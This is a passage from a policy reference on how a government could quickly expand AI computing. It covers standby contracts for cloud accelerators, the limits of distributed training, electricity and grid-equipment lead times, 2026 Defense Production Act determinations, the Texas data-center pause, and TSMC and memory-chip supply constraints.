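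The government could also buy the accelerators and use them for work that it can interrupt, as the 2021 blueprint suggested for its extra machines. The table compares the three arrangements over five years, first with no emergency and then with a single three-month call. It assumes that the interruptible work is worth 70 percent of what the machines cost, and that the company charges the government $200 million for the three months, a quarter of the yearly hardware cost.

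| Arrangement | Five-year cost with no emergency | Five-year cost with one three-month call |
|---|---|---|
| Government owns idle accelerators | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Government owns accelerators and uses them for interruptible work | $1.2 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Government buys a standby right | $0.4 billion | $0.6 billion |

At these prices, the standby right costs less than owning accelerators and keeping them idle until needed, unless the government expects to use them for more than four and a half of the five years. If the company charged twice as much during a call, the threshold would fall to two and a quarter years. The comparison leaves out electricity, buildings and staff, which could change the totals considerably.

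The 10 percent price is the weakest assumption. A company would want the payment to cover at least its expected loss, which is the yearly chance of a call multiplied by the loss a call would cause. A payment of $80 million covers a 10 percent yearly chance of losing $800 million, but a 20 percent chance would require $160 million. A call would also be most likely once a race had begun, when the company's other customers would pay most for computing. The company's losses would be larger then, so a price based on ordinary market conditions would be too low.

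A public market would make such rights easier to price. The Action Plan recommended spot and forward markets for computing, where buyers could purchase capacity immediately or agree now on a price for later delivery. The main aim was to help universities and startups, but officials could also use forward prices to see what companies expected future computing to be worth.

The standby right is cheap partly because it only reallocates existing accelerators. The $4 billion reserve adds 100,000 accelerators only if manufacturers can produce them without delaying other orders, which depends on the supply of chips and memory. If they cannot, the government will have taken the machines from other buyers years before it needs them.

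### Terms of a standby contract

If the Pentagon wanted the right to use 20,000 of a cloud company's accelerators for up to 90 days, the contract would first have to define what triggers that right. Everyone can see a hurricane, but the evidence that a rival has begun a crash program may be secret and ambiguous, and the company cannot check it. The contract could let a named official certify the emergency and require the government to pay each time it invoked the right, which would discourage casual use. It would also need rules for ending the government's use. The 2021 blueprint required such rules in advance because officials who have obtained scarce computing may be reluctant to return it.

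The notice period depends on what the machines are doing. A developer can usually save a training run, stop it, and resume later. A company serving live users needs time to move them elsewhere or turn them away. The contract might therefore require 5,000 accelerators within a day and the other 15,000 within a week. Like the stages of the air fleet, this schedule would also let officials respond to a limited crisis without taking all the accelerators at once.

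To define the volume fully, the contract should name the chip generation, the sites, the speed of the connections between machines, and the electricity and storage that come with them, as well as the number of accelerators. Otherwise the company could meet its obligation with its oldest equipment. A clause that lets the government claim newer chips as the company installs them would answer Lehane's concern that strategic compute must be refreshable, and the company's ordinary customers would pay for most of the upgrades. The contract should also bar the company from promising the same machines to another agency.

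Security clearance is harder to arrange after signing than any of these terms. The company needs cleared staff and an approved facility before the emergency, because buying commercial capacity would not give the intelligence agencies either one. The cheapest accelerators to keep on standby are the ones commercial customers use every day, but they are the least suitable for secret work. The Pentagon could use them for unclassified tasks to free some of its secure machines. Or it could pay for secure sites that do lower-priority government work in normal times, which costs more but provides capacity for the most sensitive models.

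Customers who could be displaced need to know that the government may take their machines. The Defense Production Act protects a company from damages when it obeys a rated order, but the company should not assume that an ordinary contract call gives it the same protection. It could offer some customers lower prices in exchange for accepting possible interruptions, which would spread the cost of the reserve to people who had agreed to bear it. If those customers include a frontier lab, the Pentagon might interrupt research that it hoped to accelerate. The labs also have little spare capacity. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Anthropic has had outages and has sometimes rationed Claude at busy times.

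Refusal rights will cause the most argument. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's position, that a provider should not be able to opt out, makes sense for a cloud company that rents out machines and has already been paid for the pledge. A lab also supplies a model and may object to a particular use, as Anthropic did at the start of its dispute with the Pentagon. NSPM-11 makes agencies less likely to accept a right to withdraw a model once they depend on it, and directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Ending a contract in a crisis would punish the company, but the government would also lose the capacity.

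The parties can avoid much of this by agreeing on permitted uses when they sign. In May 2026 officials said the government was finalizing a classified contract that would keep Anthropic's models available to the NSA. The contract omitted the phrase "any lawful use" and barred the agency from using the models on Americans' data. The White House wanted it to be a template for contracts with other companies. The spy agencies could accept these limits fairly easily because the law already restricts what they may collect on Americans, but the Pentagon might find similar limits on weapons harder to accept.

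The contract should include drills, because an untested claim on computing capacity may fail for mundane technical reasons. Once a year, the Pentagon could call for a small part of the capacity without warning, load the models it expects to use, and measure how long it takes before analysts can work with them. A drill would show whether a new model needed chips the reserve lacked and whether staff clearances had lapsed, and it would help company and government staff get used to working together. Each interruption costs money, so the contract should state how many drills the annual payment covers.

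### Why capacity to run models may not train a new one

The 2020 consortium could spread its work over many separate machines because each project needed only some of them. Inference can be spread the same way, so a government could run a model almost as well on 100,000 accelerators across twenty cities as on 100,000 in one place.

Training is harder to divide. At each step, the machines process different portions of the data, work out how the model's settings should change, and combine their results before the next step begins. Suppose a model has a trillion settings and the machines must exchange two bytes for each, or two trillion bytes in all. One site with 50,000 accelerators takes 20 seconds to do the calculations for a step. Adding a second site of the same size cuts that to ten seconds, but the two sites must then exchange their results.

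Over a connection that carries 100 gigabits a second, the exchange takes 160 seconds. Each training step then takes the two sites 170 seconds, compared with 20 seconds at one site alone. To match the speed of one site, they would need a connection of 1.6 terabits a second. These numbers are illustrative, and developers can reduce the delay by exchanging results less often or compressing them. But a lab would be taking a risk if it first tried training this way at full scale in an emergency.

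Some parts of training are better suited to scattered machines than others. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt many practice tasks and rewarding the successful attempts. Generating those attempts is much like serving users, so an inference fleet could do it while a single well-connected site updated the model. A standby contract might therefore support a training run if it guaranteed one large site as well as many smaller ones, but probably not if it guaranteed only the smaller sites.

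Even a suitable site provides only the computing, because a cloud company cannot pledge a lab's methods, data or researchers. If the government wanted standby capacity to train a new frontier model, it would need an agreement with a lab as well as with the owner of the accelerators, and the lab would have to be willing to set aside its own plans when the government activated the agreement.

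## Electricity for data centers and the April 2026 grid determinations

A large training site needs all its electricity in one place. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 30 megawatts to train, as much as 25,000 American households use. By December 2025, OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 Nvidia chips on more than 200 megawatts. Leading AI developers expect a single training run to need 5 gigawatts by 2028 to 2030. A government can stockpile AI chips, but it can use them only where a power supply of that size already exists.

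Electricity is cheap compared with the hardware it runs. The institute put its yearly cost at about 5 percent of the hardware's. Waiting for electricity is much more expensive. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modeled a 100-megawatt American data center worth about $10 billion over a 12-year life. A one-year delay cost it about $550 million, compared with $441 million if electricity prices doubled. They based the model mainly on public data and trust its trends more than any single figure.

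### From an empty site to a running data center

A developer needs a site, and then land-use and environmental permits from federal, state and local authorities. The local utility has to approve a connection and may have to build a new line. If the region has too little generation, somebody must also build a power plant. At the site, transformers lower the voltage to a level the building can use, and circuit breakers cut the current when something fails. The cooling system also has to work before the chips can run.

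Anthropic's policy report *Build AI in America* (2025) gives lead times for most of these steps. Some of these estimates are dated. For example, its range for connecting power plants comes from a study of projects in the queue at the end of 2022.

| Step | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and environmental permits | Can take years | Anthropic, 2025 |
| New transmission line | More than 10 years on average | Anthropic, 2025 |
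| Connecting a new power plant to the grid | 4 to 6 years | Anthropic, 2025 |
| Transformers and circuit breakers from US makers | About 3 years | Anthropic, 2025 |
| Gas turbines from GE Vernova, the largest maker | Reportedly sold out beyond 2030 | Institute for Progress, 2025 |
| Building a gigawatt-scale data center | Up to 2 years | Anthropic, 2025 |
| Typical US data center, from project approval to running chips | About 24 months | Phillips-Robins and colleagues, 2026 |

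Cooling has no separate row because builders install it during construction. It can still delay a project earlier, since some systems use a lot of water and regulators in dry regions want to know where the water will come from.

Some of these waits overlap, and others run one after another. Developers generally need every approval except the grid connection before they start building. Suppose permits take two years, construction takes two and transformers take three to arrive. A developer who orders the transformers on the first day can open after four years. One who waits for the permits before paying for the transformers can open after five. If the permits were already in place when the government decided to surge, the wait would fall to three years, the time it takes to get the transformers. If the transformers were also in storage, it would fall to two.

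Companies have often moved faster than the table suggests. OpenAI had the first 147 megawatts at Abilene running in 13 months. By September 2026 Oracle, which is developing the campus, had delivered six of its eight buildings, which the research group Epoch AI estimates at 618 megawatts. But the 24-month median leaves out early land permitting and planning, which companies rarely disclose.

Another reason is that many developers no longer wait for the grid and instead generate electricity on their own site, or "behind the meter", as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis. But these developers then have to wait for turbines. If GE Vernova has sold its output beyond 2030, a government that suddenly wanted turbines would have to take another buyer's place in the queue or settle for smaller, less efficient machines.

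### What Trump determined in April 2026

On April 20, 2026, President Trump signed five determinations under section 303 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government pay for new production capacity. One covers the electric grid, and the other four cover coal and baseload power, natural gas, petroleum, and large-scale energy infrastructure.

In *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (White House, 2026), Trump found that the country's capacity to design, produce and deploy large grid equipment was "dangerously limited". He blamed foreign competition, long production lead times and dependence on imports. He also made the findings on need and cost that section 303 requires.

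The determination covers transformers, transmission lines and conductors, substations, high-voltage circuit breakers, power control electronics, protective relays and capacitor banks. It also covers the special steel used in transformer cores, and related raw materials and manufacturing tools. Gas turbines and cooling equipment are not on the list, although the determination on large-scale energy infrastructure might cover them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* interprets that determination as a catch-all for any other energy project the administration wants to support.

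President Biden signed a similar determination on transformers and grid components in June 2022. Nearly four years later, Trump described much the same shortage, which suggests that a determination has little effect without funding.

*Unleashing the Defense Production Act to Boost Domestic Energy*, by the law firm Burr & Forman, notes that Trump's determinations created no new funding. The firm doubts that the Defense Production Act Fund alone could pay for large energy programs, because the fund can carry over only $750 million from year to year. Congress provided $1 billion for work under the act in its July 2025 budget law, but the Federation of American Scientists warned that the Pentagon might already have committed part of it to a deal with the rare-earths company MP Materials.

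Larger sums are available or proposed. The same budget law gave the Energy Department $200 billion of loan authority through 2028, according to S&P Global, but borrowers have to repay the loans. The Pentagon asked for $30.4 billion for the Defense Production Act in fiscal year 2027, nearly 100 times the previous year's amount. Almost all of the requested money depends on Congress passing another budget reconciliation bill, and the Energy Department might receive only part of it.

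### What the government has bought since

In the autumn of 2026 the Energy Department announced plans to support at least two grid projects with Defense Production Act money, but neither announcement marked a completed purchase.

The larger one is a second high-voltage link, about 223 miles long, between southern and interior Alaska. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Alaska Railbelt Transmission Project* (2026) offers up to $150 million toward an estimated cost of $418 million. The $150 million is three times the amount above which section 303 normally requires an act of Congress, but Trump had waived that requirement in April. The department justified the line by citing the needs of Alaska's towns, military bases and mines, not data centers.

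The other project is more relevant to AI. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project* (2026) announces up to $50 million to increase the capacity of existing power lines. Utilities will replace some wires with ones that carry more current, and will monitor conditions along the lines so that operators can load them closer to their real limit. The department expects 290 megawatts of extra capacity, one to four years sooner than with conventional upgrades. The project will take four years, and the expected gain is a little under half of what Oracle had delivered at Abilene by September.

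Together the two awards could use a fifth of the $1 billion. Neither will put a spare transformer into storage.

The department is also using a separate $375 million appropriation for grid equipment, which Congress provided outside the Defense Production Act. On October 30 it invited bids for the first $237 million. Legal 500's *DOE Opens $237 Million Funding Opportunity For Grid Equipment Supply Chains* (2026) reports that $50 million will go toward repairing and reusing old equipment and $187 million toward domestic materials and parts, such as electrical steel and copper windings. The department expects to make the awards on September 23, 2027. Suppliers of materials then have up to a year to prepare and up to three years to expand production, so a supplier that used all the time allowed would finish in September 2031. The added production would come far too late for a surge that starts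 soon, but it could help with a later one.

Another federal policy may make equipment harder to obtain in the meantime. On August 26 Trump signed an order that lets the Energy Department block purchases of foreign grid equipment it considers a security risk. According to National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order Regarding Bulk Power System Equipment* (2026), the order does not ban purchases immediately, and the department must publish its rules by December 24. The order responds to a real danger, since investigators have periodically found hidden access points in Chinese-made energy components. But buyers already wait about three years for equipment from American manufacturers, and the order could send those manufacturers more customers before they can serve them.

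### Three ways to hold power ready

The most complete form of reserve is a prepared site with permits and a working power connection but no chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that France has identified several turnkey sites for large AI data centers. Old coal plants are a cheaper starting point because the land already has heavy electrical equipment. The Institute for Progress counted 74 American coal plants, totaling 35 gigawatts of capacity, that their owners planned to retire by the end of 2029. Keeping some of them open would also preserve generation, but they pollute heavily.

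An owner who keeps a powered site empty saves the price of the chips, which make up most of a data center's cost, but the site would be valuable to somebody else. If a company could fill a 100-megawatt site with accelerators immediately, keeping it empty for a year would cost roughly $550 million, the Carnegie model's estimate for a year's delay. A one-gigawatt reserve would cost ten times as much if the cost scales with capacity. The cost is much lower when chips are scarce, because nobody could fill the site.

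A government could instead stockpile the equipment that takes longest to arrive. Anthropic proposed federal reserves of critical grid components and turbines, along with loans and loan guarantees for their manufacturers. Transformers are better suited to stockpiling than accelerators because the technology changes slowly and a stored unit stays useful for years. But each transformer has to match the voltage and size its site needs, so the government would have to settle on a few standard designs. The factories are already behind on orders, and unless they expanded, filling the reserve would initially delay other projects. The reserve would help in a surge only at sites that already had permits.

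The cheapest option may be data centers that cut their demand when the grid is strained. Grids are built for the few hours of the year when demand is highest, often during extreme heat or cold, and have spare capacity at most other times. Analysts can estimate the benefit by adding a new data center's demand to the grid's record of hourly demand and counting the hours when the total exceeds what the grid can supply.

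In a hypothetical grid that can supply 100 gigawatts and where ordinary demand peaks at 95, there is room for only 5 gigawatts of new data centers that must never lose power. If ordinary demand exceeds 85 gigawatts in only 100 hours a year, and averages 88 in those hours, the grid could serve 15 gigawatts of data centers, provided they cut back during those hours. They would give up an average of 3 gigawatts in those hours, or about 0.2 percent of their yearly electricity, and 10 gigawatts in the worst hour. This example treats the grid as a single pool, but the lines into a particular site may be full when the grid as a whole is not.

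According to the Carnegie figures, a 100-megawatt data center with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it opens, or about $2.4 billion a year. If that revenue never fell over the 12 years, the center could shut down completely for about 167 hours a year before losing the $550 million that a one-year delay would cost. Revenue will probably fall as the chips age, so the center could accept even more hours. A company that could connect a year earlier by agreeing to occasional cuts should therefore usually agree. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend that governments let operators plan for this kind of flexibility.

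The calculation leaves out the difficulty of saving, stopping and restarting a training run across tens of thousands of machines. The Institute for Progress stresses that companies want to run expensive chips around the clock, and in a race they would resist cuts even more. Still, 167 hours is about a week, far less time than a lab would lose waiting years for a new power plant.

Existing flexible data centers could also make room for a surge. If a government had agreements with companies that serve AI users, it could ask them to cut their demand so that a training site on the same part of the grid could use the power. This would only move electricity between users, and it would fail if the companies had already promised the same cuts to the grid operator for heat waves.

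### Plans to build faster

In 2025, the Institute for Progress proposed "Special Compute Zones," regions where the federal government would help companies build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts each, about 50 times larger than the biggest clusters at the time. Officials would choose federal land, retiring coal sites, and places with nuclear plants or good geothermal prospects. They would shorten environmental reviews, help finance new power plants, and use the Defense Production Act to speed up permits and relieve shortages of parts. In return, companies would have to protect their models against theft by foreign governments.

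The institute cites Operation Warp Speed as evidence that the government can move this quickly. The comparison suits power plants fairly well, since engineers already know how to build gas and nuclear plants. But turbine makers have little output left for the government to redirect in the way it redirected vaccine supplies. The zones also depend on permits, but the grid determination Trump signed in April 2026 deals only with purchases and finance.

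Anthropic's report, published a few months later, made many of the same proposals. Anthropic estimated that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. It proposed that the government lease military and Energy Department land for data centers, which would avoid state and local zoning, and conduct one broad environmental review instead of one for each project. The Energy Department would use its power to form partnerships on transmission lines to avoid lengthy state reviews. If necessary for national security, the government could require utilities to connect a project. Anthropic argued that the president could do all this without new powers from Congress. Anthropic would benefit directly because it needs the electricity.

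Phillips-Robins and colleagues are more cautious about federal help. They oppose spending public money on an industry that is already profitable. They want democracies to gain ground on China without speeding up the buildout as a whole, and would offer quick reviews to projects that use clean energy or pay for grid improvements.

All three proposals aim to build data centers that companies would fill immediately, so none would create a reserve by itself. But any of them could be adapted to leave a prepared site if the government completed the permits and power connections for a zone and then stopped. The government would also have to keep companies from moving in. One Wall Street analyst told the Carnegie researchers that "power rules everything right now", so keeping them out would be difficult.

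### The pause in Texas

Texas has the country's fastest-growing data center market, partly because developers there have faced fewer obstacles. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told state regulators and ERCOT, which runs the state's main grid, to stop approving connections for new data centers until they had audited the projects. According to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026), large customers had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand. About 90 percent of the requests came from data centers.

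Abbott wanted to know each project's owners, tax breaks, power and water use, and effect on its neighbors. ERCOT postponed "Batch Zero", its first study of how much power it could allocate to a group of projects. Projects could continue if they were outside ERCOT's territory or would generate all their own electricity.

The 474 gigawatts greatly overstate what companies will build. Thomas Gleeson, chair of the state's utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). Developers can file several requests for one planned data center, so the total can count the same demand more than once. A 2025 state law requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests in Texas, prove that they control a site, and pay for most of the grid upgrades they need. They must also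 accept being cut off in an emergency, so Texas has already adopted a basic form of flexible demand.

In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. The state's environmental agency still approved some construction permits, then suspended them after advocacy groups noticed and shut its online filing system. On November 3 Abbott lost reelection to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to halt all data center approvals until the legislature passed new laws. The agency resumed environmental permits on November 16, and one of the first went to a $24 billion gas-powered data center that SpaceX plans at Starbase, near Brownsville.

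Texas's environmental agency restarted permitting for data centers, but grid connection approvals had apparently not resumed by late November. Headlines such as Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* wrongly suggest a complete reversal. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a Texas Tribune story, reports that 93 percent of the 465 projects ERCOT surveyed had responded. ERCOT plans to submit its findings on December 10, and the utility commission plans to discuss them a week later.

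Developers are hurrying to obtain permits before Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027. New York has already imposed a one-year ban on data centers larger than 50 megawatts. A project on federal land would avoid local zoning but would still need ERCOT's approval to draw power from the Texas grid. The political scientist Nancy Sims, in La Nación's *Antes de que asuma Hinojosa*, expects a Texas moratorium to apply only to new projects because the state cannot freeze construction halfway through. A site that already had its permits and power connection would probably be safe, but the state could block one that a government had only planned.

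## Chip factories: Arizona, Taiwan and the memory shortage

A site with permits and power is useful in a surge only if its owner can get accelerators to fill it. American companies design most of the world's accelerators, but Asian factories make most of them. Nvidia, the largest designer, owns no chip factories. It relies on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a contract manufacturer, to make its chips, and it buys much of its memory from SK Hynix of South Korea.

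### From silicon to accelerator

A chip factory, or fab, makes chips on wafers, which are polished silicon discs 30 centimeters across. Machines coat each wafer with thin films, project a circuit pattern onto it with light, etch the pattern into the surface, and repeat the cycle for dozens of layers. A finished wafer holds several dozen large processor chips. The industry labels each generation of this process in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer generations.

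Meanwhile a memory company makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It starts with DRAM, a computer's ordinary working memory, then thins the chips, stacks eight or more of them, and connects them with vertical wires. Next, in advanced packaging, a plant mounts the processor and several memory stacks side by side on a base whose fine wiring links them. Engineers test the parts along the way, because one faulty part found after packaging can ruin an expensive set of good ones, and they test the finished accelerator at the end.

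In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, estimated that the most advanced wafers take 14 to 20 weeks to process and that packaging and testing add about six more. The research firm TrendForce said in 2024 that HBM takes more than six months from the first wafer to delivery. If the processors take about four months, the memory six, and packaging and testing two, a buyer who orders the processors and memory on the same day gets accelerators after eight months, assuming every factory has capacity free for the order. That is nearly half of the 18-month surge in this reference's opening example.

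### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed the start to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. But according to a transcript on the industry site SemiWiki, the company said high-volume production began in the fourth quarter of 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement.

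TSMC now needs four or five quarters to build a fab abroad, compared with up to three years for its first Arizona project, according to Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), which cites a Taiwanese newspaper. American customers pressed TSMC to speed up its second Arizona fab, and in January 2026 it moved the start of production from 2028 to the second half of 2027, according to Focus Taiwan.

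Arizona's current share of TSMC's advanced output is hard to state because the company reports revenue by process generation, not by factory. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) describes the first fab as a 4-nanometer plant that was still raising its output in July. TSMC counts 4-nanometer chips in its 5-nanometer category, which brought in 33 percent of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Taiwan makes most of those chips, so Arizona's share of wafer revenue is well below 33 percent. Another third of the revenue came from 3- and 2-nanometer chips, which Arizona does not yet make. Nvidia's newest accelerators, the Rubin generation, use the 3-nanometer process.

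Hartware reports that factories outside Taiwan could hold about 20 percent of TSMC's total capacity by 2028. By 2030, the United States could have 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometers and below. TSMC introduces each new process in Taiwan because the factory has to work closely with the research staff, as chief executive C.C. Wei explained in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

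Packaging is a more immediate gap, because accelerator processors made in Arizona generally have to be sent to Asia to be packaged. In January TSMC was still applying for a permit to build an advanced packaging plant in Arizona. In July it pledged to invest another $100 billion in the state, for a total of $265 billion. The plan includes packaging plants that would let American customers have chips made and packaged domestically, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs*. TSMC has given no schedule for the new investment and says the pace will depend on demand.

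In October Wei also confirmed that TSMC was studying sites in Texas. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of that month's results call, the company was discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip plant planned by Elon Musk. Wei insisted that TSMC would have to operate any such plant itself.

### The memory shortage

In March 2026 Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Group, which controls SK Hynix, said the memory industry's wafer supply was more than 20 percent short of demand. He expected the shortage to last until about 2030 because adding wafer capacity takes at least four to five years (Tom's Hardware, *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*). SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, gave the same date in August, and the company repeated it in October.

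The shortage began with demand for AI, but it spread to ordinary DRAM when SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron moved production to HBM, which earns more. The research firm Gartner forecast that prices for memory and solid-state drives would rise 130 percent in 2026 and that PC shipments would fall by about 10 percent. By moving production to HBM, the memory companies have already carried out much of the reallocation that a government might order in a crisis.

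SK Hynix benefits when customers believe the shortage will last, because they are then more likely to sign long contracts. Its third-quarter operating profit was about 80 percent of revenue. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reports that long-term agreements already cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. But even after a rally in late October, its shares were down by just over half from their mid-year peak, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow. A slowdown could end the shortage well before 2030.

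New factories will arrive slowly, even with public money. In December 2024, Washington finalized $458 million in grants and up to $500 million in loans for SK Hynix's plant in West Lafayette, Indiana. The company broke ground 20 months later and expects to begin volume production in the third quarter of 2029, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). The plant will turn DRAM wafers shipped from South Korea into HBM rather than make memory from scratch, according to 황 (2026), in *곽노정 "메모리 공급 부족 2030년까지⋯美 추가 투자도 열려 있어"*.

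| New plant | What it will do | Expected date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Tainan, Taiwan | 3 nm wafers | Production in first half of 2027 | TSMC |
| TSMC, second Arizona fab | 3 nm wafers | Production in third quarter of 2027 | 张 |
| SK Hynix, Cheongju, South Korea | HBM packaging and testing | Completion by end of 2027 | Tom's Hardware |
| TSMC, Tainan, a further fab | 3 nm wafers | Production in first half of 2028 | 张 |
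| Samsung, Pyeongtaek, South Korea | DRAM | 2028 | Tom's Hardware |
| Micron, Hiroshima, Japan | HBM | First output in 2028 | Tom's Hardware |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | HBM packaging | Production in third quarter of 2029 | The Korea Times |

A surge that began in late 2026 could count on few of these plants in its first year.

### What an order changes when every line is full

A government order can put one customer ahead of another, but AI already gets most of the best capacity. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI accelerators, made up 66 percent of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and smartphones made up 22 percent. If TSMC switched all its smartphone capacity to high-performance computing, output in that category would rise by about a third, assuming revenue is roughly proportional to capacity.

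The real gain would be smaller. TSMC makes some phone chips on the same 3-nanometer lines as accelerators, so it could switch those lines to accelerators. But accelerators also need advanced packaging, and Wei said in July that his packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Extra processors would wait in storage for packaging and memory. An order would do more good if it allocated the accelerators that the factories were already going to finish.

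US priority rules bind only companies under US jurisdiction, so a rated order could reach Nvidia and TSMC's Arizona subsidiary but could not compel TSMC's fabs in Taiwan or SK Hynix's in South Korea. If the Pentagon gave Nvidia a rated order for 20,000 accelerators in a quarter when TSMC was already making 500,000 for Nvidia, Nvidia could fill the order from that output. TSMC's fabs in Taiwan would not have to change anything, and total production would not rise.

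If Nvidia needed extra wafers to fill the order, it would have to persuade TSMC to provide them. TSMC's stated policy is not to favor any customer when capacity is tight. South Korea is a slightly easier case, because the Pentagon signed a nonbinding arrangement with it in 2023 under which each government can ask the other's companies to put its defense orders first.

Washington has stronger powers to stop foreign production than to direct it. Foreign fabs depend on American equipment and software, and in 2020 the United States used this dependence to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. A similar ban on other customers would free some capacity, but the manufacturer would still choose who received it. Washington can also apply pressure through tariffs. In January 2026 the United States agreed to cut its tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent, and Taiwanese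 companies agreed to invest $250 billion in America, according to DonanımHaber's *TSMC, ABD’deki 165 milyar dolarlık yatırımını büyütecek*. The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027* reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, did not directly answer a question about further commitments tied to lower tariffs. Deals like this can bring factories to America in a few years, but they do not redirect the accelerators due next month.

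### The stake in Intel

The US government can also own part of a chipmaker. In August 2025 it acquired 10 percent of Intel, the leading American manufacturer of advanced chips, for $8.9 billion (Avcioglu 2026, Anadolu Agency). In May 2026, President Trump said he should have asked for more.

The government's stake in Intel makes more sense as a way to keep a second advanced manufacturer in business in the United States than as a way to secure chips. The stake gives the government no claim on Intel's output. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also didn't need shares to get priority, because Intel's American factories already have to accept rated orders.

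Intel could not quickly replace TSMC. Wei, who has an interest in keeping TSMC's customers, thinks changing manufacturers takes about five years, because a customer has to learn the new manufacturer's process, make test chips, adapt its design and wait for capacity. Intel might help sooner with packaging. Wei welcomed EMIB-T, Intel's rival packaging method, because it could take some of the load from TSMC's own plants. An Intel packaging line that could handle processors from TSMC's Arizona fab would also remove one of the trips to Asia.

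### The car-chip shortage of 2021

The 2021 car chip shortage shows how long reallocation takes even when chipmakers are willing. Carmakers cut their chip orders in early 2020, when the pandemic closed their plants, and chipmakers gave the capacity to producers of laptops and other electronics. Car sales recovered faster than the carmakers expected, and by January 2021 Ford, Volkswagen and others were cutting production for lack of chips. The American, German and Japanese governments asked Taiwan for help, and TSMC said that month that it was reallocating capacity to car chips.

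Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told *60 Minutes* in spring 2021 that supply in this industry takes seven to eight months to work through. That year TSMC made about 60 percent more microcontrollers, the small chips that control car parts such as brakes and windows, than in 2020. It expected the shortage to ease greatly for its own customers from the third quarter, roughly six months after it agreed to help.

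TSMC moved wafer capacity as promised, but cars were still scarce because the bottleneck had shifted to packaging and testing. COVID outbreaks in Malaysia that summer slowed the plants that do this work for many car chips, and Toyota cut its planned production for September by 40 percent. In September the consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would reduce the industry's 2021 output by 7.7 million vehicles.

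Nvidia deals directly with TSMC, whereas a carmaker buys from a parts company, which buys from a chip company, which may then hire TSMC, so a reallocation for AI would be easier to arrange than one for cars. It would probably not be much faster, because accelerators spend longer in the fab than car chips and then need memory and packaging, which are both already in short supply. A reasonable minimum estimate is seven or eight months.

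The carmakers had little stock to cover the wait. The US Commerce Department surveyed chip users and found that the median company's inventory had fallen from 40 days of supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. Even 40 days would have covered less than a fifth of a seven-month delay.

### Finished chips, parts, places in line or spare factories

To shorten the wait, a government can hold something ready at any stage of production. The times below use the same round numbers as before, and the last row also uses TSMC's schedule for its second Arizona fab. TSMC had finished the building by January 2026, and Hartware reported that equipment installation would start in October, so the fab should go from empty building to volume production in about ten months.

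| What the government holds | Time to finished accelerators | What could still cause delay |
|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | None | Data centers and power |
| Processors and memory, not yet packaged | 2 months | Packaging |
| Memory only | 6 months | Wafers and packaging |
| Reserved places at every stage | 8 months | Foreign suppliers that do not honor the contract |
| Spare fab, staffed and running at a low rate | 8 months | Memory and packaging |
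| Empty fab building | About 12 months | Equipment, memory and packaging |

A stockpile of finished accelerators would give a surge the fastest start, but the chips are expensive to keep idle and soon become outdated. They may also be hard to buy. TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centers to make sure its chips will be used rather than stored. A government stockpile would store them, so officials would need the company's cooperation.

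Unpackaged parts cost less than finished accelerators and are easy to store, but they become outdated just as fast. Memory is especially inflexible because SK Hynix now develops HBM with particular customers from an early stage, so a stack made for one generation of accelerator may not suit the next. A memory stockpile would work best if the government continually used and replaced it as part of its ordinary purchases.

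Reserved places avoid that problem because the factory makes whatever is newest when the government uses them. SK Hynix already sells something similar through long-term agreements that commit future capacity to particular buyers. The government could buy part of the remaining capacity for 2027 and 2028 and resell it each quarter if there were no emergency. Total output would not change, so some company would get less memory in a surge. Because the supplier is abroad, the right to that capacity would depend on the contract and on the supplier's government, which might have its own emergency at the same time.

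Officials would also have trouble judging how much to reserve. Wei said in July that each customer tells him the truth about its needs but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because every company plans to win. A government that measured the shortage by adding up those forecasts would reserve too much.

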